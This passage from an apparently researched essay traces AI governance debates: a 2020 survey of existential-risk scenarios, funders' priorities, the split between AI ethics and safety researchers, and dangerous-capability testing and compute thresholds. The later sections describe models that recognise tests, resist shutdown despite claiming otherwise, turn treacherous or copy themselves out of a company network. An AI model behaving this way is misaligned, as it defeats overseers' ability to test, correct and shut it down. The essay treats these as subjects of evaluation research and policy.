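Dafoe wrote as though many of his colleagues still put superintelligence first. A survey in August 2020 gave a rough indication of whether they did. Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent it to 135 researchers, mostly at organisations working on AI safety or governance, including FHI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) gives a shortened version of the results.

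Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the one that happened:

- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The survey called this scenario "Superintelligence".
- Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
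- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future, as in Part I.
- A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These medians add up to less than 100%, which can happen even when each person's answers add up to 100%. They also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* described the fuller results, which Clarke and colleagues had not made public. The median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, although individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying that 10% by the median for each named scenario gives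 a rough estimate of 1% per scenario.

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" lay between 5% and 20%. Clarke and colleagues compared this spread with an extreme case in which respondents form six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The average distance from the mean would be about 28 percentage points in that case, and was between 9 and 18 points in the survey. Opinions were therefore well short of complete polarisation, but still far apart compared with means of 15–25%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

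Losing control of AI was still the largest single concern. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned systems a combined probability of 50%. The survey did not list most of the dangers in Dafoe's essay as separate options. Respondents would have had to count value erosion and the decline of public deliberation under "other". Few can have had only those dangers in mind, since most of the alternatives they described, unlike Dafoe's, had no public write-up.

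Clarke and colleagues listed several limitations and advised caution. The scenarios overlap, and the 60 people who did not reply may have held different views. The definition of catastrophe included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it permanently falls short of its potential. It also included disasters that better AI would have prevented, and Clarke later agreed that the instructions should have made this clearer.

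One reader tried to use the results to compare the importance of alignment research and cooperation research. Clarke replied that the scenarios do not correspond to fields of work in that way. Better cooperation, for instance, might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

### Changed minds, new members and new options

Garfinkel and his colleagues had disagreed about whether people in the field had changed their minds or new people with different views had joined. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the survey's one piece of direct evidence on the question, and new arrivals cannot explain it, because respondents were describing changes in their own views.

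But people don't always remember accurately what they believed years ago, and the figure doesn't show how far anyone's estimate fell. The probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so someone who starts to take war seriously must lower another estimate, even if superintelligence seems as plausible as before. Clarke and colleagues made a similar point, and noted that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Many respondents may have changed their answers because they had heard of more possibilities, rather than because they had come to doubt a sudden jump in capability, as Garfinkel's criticism would predict.

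The evidence that changes in membership shifted the field's concerns is weaker. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy work were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and technical people about misalignment. Reading from graphs, the blog put the difference at something like 10% versus 15%. If that is right, recruiting policy specialists would have changed the average only a little. For example, if technical researchers give war 10% and policy people give it 15%, raising the share of policy people from a fifth to three-fifths would raise the average from 11% to 13%. The comparison is between occupations, not between older and newer members, so new members could still have mattered in other ways. They may also have thought of the new scenarios and persuaded their colleagues.

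In Muehlhauser's account, recruitment played a larger part. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported spending hundreds of hours discussing goals with "veterans" of the field. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether faster AI progress would be better or worse and which paths to catastrophe were most likely. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier, partly because there were more veterans and so more views.

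On balance, existing members revised their estimates, while new people probably added to the variety. Separating the two effects would require asking the same people the same questions again several years later, which even the closest later surveys did not do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom only about 9% were safety researchers. Field found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and noted that data on which scenarios experts find most plausible were still lacking.

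For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds in late 2025. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2030. Competition between developers or states, a structural risk, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new precautions. The result cannot show how the 2020 respondents' opinions developed, because this panel came from a much wider population and considered catastrophes far smaller than existential ones.

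### What funders and organisations did

Open Philanthropy had accepted a wide definition of the problem since Karnofsky's 2016 essays, but it still judged each danger by longtermist standards. In the 2020 account of its grants, Muehlhauser focused on transformative AI. He wrote that a few narrow systems could in theory count as transformative, if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this caused an unintended war. He added in a footnote that such a case might not be typical of what Open Philanthropy would fund, because donations might have little influence on it and even a very large nuclear war might not matter much to the long-run future.

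The main difficulty was "sign uncertainty", or not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy illustrated the problem with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected benefit is only 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

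This uncertainty was a reason to make grants that would be useful under many risk models. Open Philanthropy paid for research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. It also paid for advice and training for governments and companies, and for scholarships and career advice. Only a few specific goals seemed clearly good enough to support directly, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe.

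By late 2020 it had listed 37 grants made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. It roughly estimated that in 22 of them more than 90% of the money went to governance work, and 14 of those 22 were made in 2020. Recipients that year included the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security and other institutes that study defence and foreign policy. The number of grants is a poor measure of spending, which varied greatly from year to year with staff time and opportunities, but the list shows that money was reaching institutions with no origins in the debate about superintelligence.

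Grants to GovAI closely followed the field-building model. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2020) reports that the centre received $450,000 in May 2020 to support visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,537,600 over two years for research and a "talent pipeline" to bring people into the field.

A shortage of suitable people and uncertainty about goals limited AI governance work more than money did. In his 2021 personal account, Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of those had the skills for AI governance. As far as he knew, the vast majority of his grants supported people who were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. He could fund them without sharing their reasons if he knew which goals to pursue, but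 he usually did not know which goals those were.

He therefore advised longtermists to build up skills and credibility for an "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if it came this century, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060. He thought many of those decisions would be made by officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and by technology firms with very large computing resources. The ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives suggest far more decision-makers than this. His funding went to many kinds of institution, but his career advice still directed people towards a few powerful governments and firms.

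In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke (2022) guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Clarke sorted their work by how close it was to a decision. "Strategy research" looks for high-level goals, "tactics research" looks for plans to achieve them, and other work turns the plans into policies, promotes them and carries them out. One such plan is for companies to promise to share extraordinary profits from AI, which could reduce both inequality and the incentive to race. Because it was uncertain how AI would develop, Clarke thought policy work should mostly build general capacities, such as government monitoring of AI. Clarke thought it should also support the few specific measures that were obviously good, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

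The dangers people focused on still varied by location. Clarke reported that organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area focused more, on average, on misalignment, while those in Britain focused on a wider range of dangers. Introductions to the subject were also starting to cover the wider range as standard. In June 2023, *A summary of current work in AI governance*, written for newcomers, described the field as covering more than preventing misalignment, and recommended Dafoe's 2018 agenda as an overview of the threats.

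One reader of Clarke's overview pointed out that many of the people who did the work it listed were not longtermists. For example, very few staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology approached AI from a longtermist perspective, although Open Philanthropy funded the centre and longtermists found its reports on semiconductor supply chains useful.

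## Researchers concerned with present harms, and attempts at common ground

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at least took money from a longtermist funder, but many other people worked on AI policy without longtermist money or arguments. They were studying harm from systems already in use, such as software that screened job applicants, predicted crime for the police or recognised faces, so they could look for people these systems had treated unfairly. Longtermists had to reason about systems that did not yet exist.

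### A separate origin

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, dates the group Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning to December 2014, the Algorithmic Justice League to November 2016 and the AI Now Institute, at New York University, to November 2017. The fairness group therefore formed a month before the Puerto Rico conference, and its members came together without a debate about superintelligence to prompt them. From 2018 these researchers also had two annual conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society).

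Safety and ethics researchers also drew on different disciplines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. In Roytburg and Miller's account, safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute it to institutions that build old inequalities into new systems. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its past decisions, and the tool rejects women because the company seldom hired them. The tool has met its objective, so an ethics researcher will ask who chose that objective and whose interests it serves.

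This account of the cause changes who can prevent the harm, and when. The company can stop using the tool, a court can award damages, a regulator can demand an audit, and the rejected applicants can organise. They can all act now and correct the tool after the first complaint, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared that developers of a superintelligence would get only one chance.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation that works in Germany and Switzerland, argues for regulation in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Its aims are to correct imbalances of power between companies, governments and the people their systems affect, and to make decisions about AI democratically legitimate. Its staff develop methods for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights, test chatbots for election misinformation and report on the working conditions of people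 who train AI.

Employees also took part in this politics. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme. According to Belfield, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The 2013 race model did not include workers who refuse to take part, but skilled AI researchers were scarce enough that their employers listened. Two Google employees who opposed another project, a censored search engine for China, warned that such protests amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and could not be the only safeguard.

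Public incidents also led to laws while many longtermists were still advising people to wait. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) mentions pushback against a discriminatory algorithm used to select UK visa applicants, an American law on AI in job interviews, and a Californian law requiring bots to identify themselves.

Belfield, who worked at CSER, described all this, along with the Puerto Rico letter, as activism by a single "AI community". But some of the people he grouped together thought others were working on the wrong problem.

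### The case against existential-risk motives

In 2016 the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Critics have since argued that the danger is speculative, that concern about it draws attention and money away from people AI already harms, and that talking about it flatters AI companies.

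AlgorithmWatch objects to the arithmetic behind longtermist priorities. If a trillion people might live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation, more than almost any policy on hiring software could save. But the calculation depends on a probability that nobody has measured, since estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from expert opinion rather than repeated trials. AlgorithmWatch also argues that such a calculation could not settle the matter, because a large benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

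A person can accept both points and still worry about extinction. The calculation needs a trillion future people only because the change in probability is so small. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone alive today can be just as worried for those people, who have rights too. The question is then whether 5% is a reasonable estimate.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined how well academic writers support such claims. In September 2024 they searched two scholarly databases and found 233 items on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, such as those that mentioned the subject only in passing. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found many bold claims with little support. A considerable proportion of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness,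 sentience or similar mental states, and one included a prediction that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

This is a poor record, but it is weaker evidence against some versions of the worry than others. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, for example, needs only a goal and the ability to pursue it, not feelings. Much of the argument also developed in books, reports and blog posts, such as *Superintelligence* and Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which a search for peer-reviewed articles leaves out. Bareis and his colleagues chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to meet higher standards, but in this field that choice may have excluded some of the strongest arguments.

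The funding is easier to document than its effects. AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but AlgorithmWatch doesn't name a bill on discrimination that failed as a result. We also can't assume that the money would otherwise have gone to people harmed by AI, because Open Philanthropy compares very different causes and might have spent it on preventing pandemics.

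AlgorithmWatch argues that superintelligence poses little threat to AI companies' profits. Either the companies keep control of it and go on making money, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. A company can therefore pay for safety research and appear responsible while avoiding accountability for what its products do now. The suspicion that companies do this became more plausible in 2023, when technology executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

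Some people who worry about extinction want things that no AI company would welcome. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies technology's effects on marginalised communities. MIRI calls for an international halt or strict controls. Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to progress, and DAIR wants people to be able to refuse a harmful system even when it is technically feasible. One text cannot represent a whole movement, but here MIRI and DAIR both reject the idea that people must accept whatever engineers can build, and Andreessen opposes both. Bareis and colleagues miss the difference between Andreessen and MIRI when they say his political connections helped advance the existential-risk agenda in Washington.

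### Whether the worry is a distraction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and blog posts to test its premises. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies direct those discussions towards the future and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems.

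They found no evidence that talk of AI risk causes investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Greater investment could also pay for work on present problems. Executives were prominent signatories of the 2023 statement, but academics, politicians and members of civil society signed it too.

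Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference, so he has a stake in the answer. The reply shows that critics have not demonstrated a causal link, but it does not rule out that a diversion took place. Someone could test this by comparing how much time legislators spent on discrimination by AI before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

A different reply is that the same work can serve both aims. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum named three ways to do this: persuading more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, supporting technical research on safer designs, and supporting policies that cover both present and future AI. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who care about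 its effects on society, a group that would include both those who study biased hiring tools and those who fear superintelligence.

Audits are a good example of common ground. An independent auditor needs access to the system, protection from the company's pressure and a regulator who will act on bad findings. These are just as useful for finding discrimination as for finding that a model can help someone build a weapon. The tests themselves have less in common, so someone still has to divide the auditors' time between them. An auditor looking for discrimination may need records of how a system has treated different groups in use, whereas a test for loss of control has to take place before the system has enough freedom to do damage.

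### Four distinctions in place of one

Several other researchers thought the quarrel rested partly on confusion. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate communities, one studying immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other studying less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that the two kinds of problem were connected in many ways, and that people working on one had good reasons to take the other seriously.

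Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the labels themselves misleading. Writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study the systems that exist now or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems that people understand fairly well or on speculative ones.
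- **Extremity:** whether to consider harm of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a person can combine them in ways that the two labels hide. For example, an algorithm in use today might deepen inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such a problem because it combines current capabilities with long-term impacts and so belonged to neither camp. On their map of the field, AI Now works on the immediate effects of current systems, while GovAI mostly studies the long-term effects of systems ranging from current to very advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in the study of longer-term effects of systems that exist or soon will.

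The labels also led people to argue about different questions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had replied to Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and how much anyone could usefully do about it today.

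Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended that researchers say which distinction they mean and state the assumptions behind their priorities. They praised Dafoe's 2018 agenda for declaring its focus on extreme risks, though they wanted him to explain it further. Such clarity can remove misunderstandings, but some disagreements will remain. They recognised that a person who believes the worst-off should come first will probably study AI's effects on social justice, however certain or extreme the other dangers are. AlgorithmWatch goes further, arguing that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermists use a method that always gives extinction overwhelming weight.

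### Present AI as a cause of later catastrophe

Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen tried to connect present harms and existential risk more directly in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They looked for ways AI already raises existential risk indirectly, through its effects on information and on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens.

Dafoe had already written about two of their concerns, races between states and automated surveillance. Their example of corporate power is a February 2021 dispute over the Australian government's proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Governments may have similar trouble making these companies take precautions with AI.

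This gives a longtermist a reason to care about surveillance and corporate power even without expecting human-level AI. It is less helpful for comparing priorities, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize about which causes lead to which effects without estimating how large the effects are. They also barely consider the benefits of AI. Someone who studies surveillance because it violates people's rights may find it odd, or even insulting, to hear that surveillance matters because it raises the risk of extinction. But AlgorithmWatch itself makes a similar argument, suggesting that human rights violations could weaken democracy, make coordination fail and leave societies unable to deal with existential threats.

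### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas instead proposed leaving the disagreement unresolved. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement accept a practical decision and set aside their dispute about why it is right. Stix and Maas proposed using one when people urgently need to deal with a shared practical problem, but either their underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon or they have too little time to reason it through. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people could support without agreeing on where rights come from.

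They argued from history that division weakens a community's influence. In 2003 Eric Drexler, who later wrote *Reframing Superintelligence*, had a public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley about nanotechnology that left the field with an oversimplified public image. Biologists, by contrast, met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s continued to agree closely on policy and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems.

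Three selected cases cannot prove that unity made the difference. The scientists in the missile case agreed on how nuclear deterrence worked as well as on a policy, so their case is better evidence for the value of cohesion than for the value of agreement without shared reasons.

Suppose the two communities jointly support a law requiring independent audits of AI systems. They can campaign together until the legislature asks which systems the law should cover. A rule based on computing power would include the largest models but miss a small hiring tool. A rule based on use in hiring, policing and welfare would cover that tool but miss a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. To choose between these rules, the legislature needs to know what the audits are for, and the two communities disagree about that. The law might cover both groups of systems if there are enough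 auditors.

These four proposals for cooperation came largely from institutes that studied catastrophic risk. Baum worked at one such institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Maas at CSER, and Prunkl at FHI. None of the proposals had an author from an organisation like AI Now. People who already suspected those institutes of taking attention and money therefore had little reason to accept, even if the offers were sincere.

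### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller measured coauthorship among AI safety and ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics. Just 9.5% were mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each person's papers, and studied the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

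They report that 83.1% of all collaborations stayed within one field, but this figure appears to leave out authors with a mixed record of safety and ethics work, who were 51% of the authors. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with their own side. If mixed authors are excluded, this works out to about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, stayed within one field. The 51% may exaggerate how many people worked seriously on both subjects, because a single keyword can make an author count as mixed.

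The remaining authors, 1,233 in safety and 1,003 in ethics, are substantially separated by field. If they had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have been within a single field.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among researchers, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist in the same network without any division between the fields. A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five collaborations connected only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

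*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what AI ethics and AI safety papers are about. The 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 organisations and various individuals, up to July 2025. They used software to find common topics, and one of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

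Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and exclusion, and safety papers with badly specified systems, including unsuitable designs and unreliable tests. Ethics researchers often involved people affected by a system in their research, which safety researchers almost never did. Only safety researchers studied ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

Both fields studied explanations of how AI systems work, the quality of benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations to help people hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want to use them to prevent the failure. Similarly, ethics researchers audit systems for bias, and safety researchers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language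 of the two sets of papers had become more similar, with safety papers moving towards the language of ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of this convergence by making all scientific prose more alike.

They recommend what they call "critical bridging", in which researchers work on shared problems while stating openly where they disagree. They contrast this with trying to discredit the other side, refusing to discuss the differences, or sharing a conference while holding separate conversations. Their evidence shows which subjects people could work on together, but not that they would agree about what to do next.

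Part of the contrast also comes from how they collected the papers. They count anything published at AIES as an ethics paper, including work by Prunkl of FHI and Belfield of CSER. The safety set contains papers from MIRI, but also from Google Research and Meta, where someone can study unreliable software without having any view about extinction.

### What these studies can reveal about motives

A paper's topic is weak evidence of its authors' motives, as FHI's early work on human enhancement showed. The author list is also weak evidence, since someone who fears extinction may co-write a paper on audits with someone who cares only about discrimination. To learn about motives, researchers have to ask people or observe how they join a field and what they learn there.

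Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023) and *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic community, a term Belfield also uses, is a network of experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy project. The approach suits a field that grew through career advice, online forums and grants from a few funders. It can help show how people came to hold the same beliefs, and whether they checked the arguments themselves or, as Garfinkel suspected, relied on one another.

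People can learn something true from their friends, or from an employer who benefits when they believe it, so knowing where people got their beliefs does not show that the beliefs are false. A community's shared outlook also does not show what motivates each member. Muehlhauser found that even veterans of longtermist AI governance agreed on very little.

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, research on the safety community is still incomplete, and nobody has done equivalent work on AI ethics. Ethics researchers also have funders, mentors and conferences that can advance a career. Until someone studies ethics researchers as closely, readers will find social explanations for safety researchers' beliefs, but mostly critics' own reasons for theirs.

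## Dangerous capabilities as a shared agenda, 2022–2026

The AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable language model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Language models learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and in the process pick up skills that nobody programmed into them, such as translating and writing computer code. Officials who had never read *Superintelligence* could now try a language model themselves, and they wanted advice immediately.

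Many of the people they turned to had been preparing for a later moment, as Flynn and Muehlhauser had advised. In July 2023, by contrast, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that uncertainty about the best kind of regulation was no reason to delay. Miles Brundage, who had commented on Flynn's advice six years earlier, was one of its 24 authors.

### Three public statements

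In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They listed four fears together: propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. Their proposed remedies were equally varied and included watermarks for synthetic images, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic disruption.

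The letter cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days, they objected that the letter focused on hypothetical minds and neglected harm that companies were already causing. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk. The total has since passed 31,000, but no leading company paused.

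Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who expected terrorists to engineer a virus could sign it alongside people who expected a misaligned superintelligence. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to address the risk of extinction while also dealing with malicious use and misinformation. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Since the statement doesn't commit signatories to any particular policy,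 an executive's signature is weak evidence of what their company would give up to reduce the risk.

The British government then held a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that serious risks could come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and did not use the word "extinction". They also called privacy, bias and fairness critically important, but the programme of work at the end of the declaration is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

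A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, lists ten companies and eleven participants on the government side, but not China. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the British government had also launched an AI Safety Institute to build its own ability to test models, and had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies.

The Bletchley summit gave officials something more practical to work on than the one-sentence statement on extinction risk had. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a computer, but they have no test for whether it would cause extinction.

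### Testing what a model could do

A dangerous capability is a model's ability, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, that triggers safeguards once tests detect it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine. Some, such as the ability to acquire weapons, would mainly help a malicious user. Situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether people are testing it, would mainly help a misaligned system evade its overseers. The list also includes the ability to build other AI systems, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

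"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment, or both. Extreme harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far less than extinction. People could therefore use the rule without agreeing about longtermism, or about whether misuse or misalignment was more likely.

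Cyberattack skill is a good example, because a criminal breaking into a hospital and a misaligned model copying itself out of a company's network would both need it. Someone worried about either event has a reason to find out whether a model has this skill, and to want safeguards if it does. People agreed on these measures for different reasons, as Stix and Maas had recommended for a different dispute.

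The authors had different views of the danger. Among them, Garfinkel had criticised the classic argument, Christiano had proposed a replacement for it, and Dafoe had urged longtermists to look beyond superintelligence.

Shevlane and his colleagues also wanted tests of alignment, meaning whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. They expected these to be harder than tests of capability. A model may say that it has no objection to being shut down but still resist when it has a real opportunity. A model that recognises a test could also behave well during it and cause harm later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Evaluators can avoid part of this difficulty by assuming the worst about a model's intentions and measuring what it can do.

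But capability tests have their own weaknesses. Months after GPT-3 became available, researchers found that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason in steps, so earlier tests had underestimated it. Some abilities also appear only at a larger scale, so tests of smaller models may give no warning of them. Repeated testing is therefore more useful if Garfinkel was right that progress is mostly gradual. Someone who expects a sudden jump would want a large margin of safety, or a halt.

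A test result has no effect until somebody decides what should follow from it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed four levels of response:

| Result of the assessment | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple questions about biology | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but great uncertainty | An assistant that summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the model's weights from high-risk parties and monitor it, perhaps for a year |
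| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check who the users are, forbid some uses and monitor the rest |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withhold the model, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

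### Regulation and computing power

Anderljung and colleagues did not think companies would do enough voluntarily. They proposed that governments help set safety standards, require developers to register and report their work, and give a regulator power to punish violations. They added that developers of the most capable models might need a licence. In 2016 Karnofsky had wanted governments to hold off on regulation, partly because it might slow useful systems. Anderljung and colleagues tried to address that concern by limiting their proposal to a small number of models.

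A law aimed at dangerous capabilities must say which models it covers, ideally before anyone trains them. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities at that stage, but its developer knows roughly how much computing power training will use. One option in the paper was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same threshold in its reporting requirements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

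This is the simplest form of compute governance, the use of computing hardware to monitor or control AI. It partly answers Shulman and Armstrong's worry that AI research would be too hard to inspect, because by 2023 the largest models needed enormous data centres, which are much easier to find.

As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reported that training algorithms were becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations now would need 4 × 10²⁵ next year and about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold over time, but the rules would then cover more developers, including small ones. Someone could also publish a model just below the threshold for others to train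 further. If millions of people could eventually afford to build dangerous models, Anderljung and his colleagues would put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

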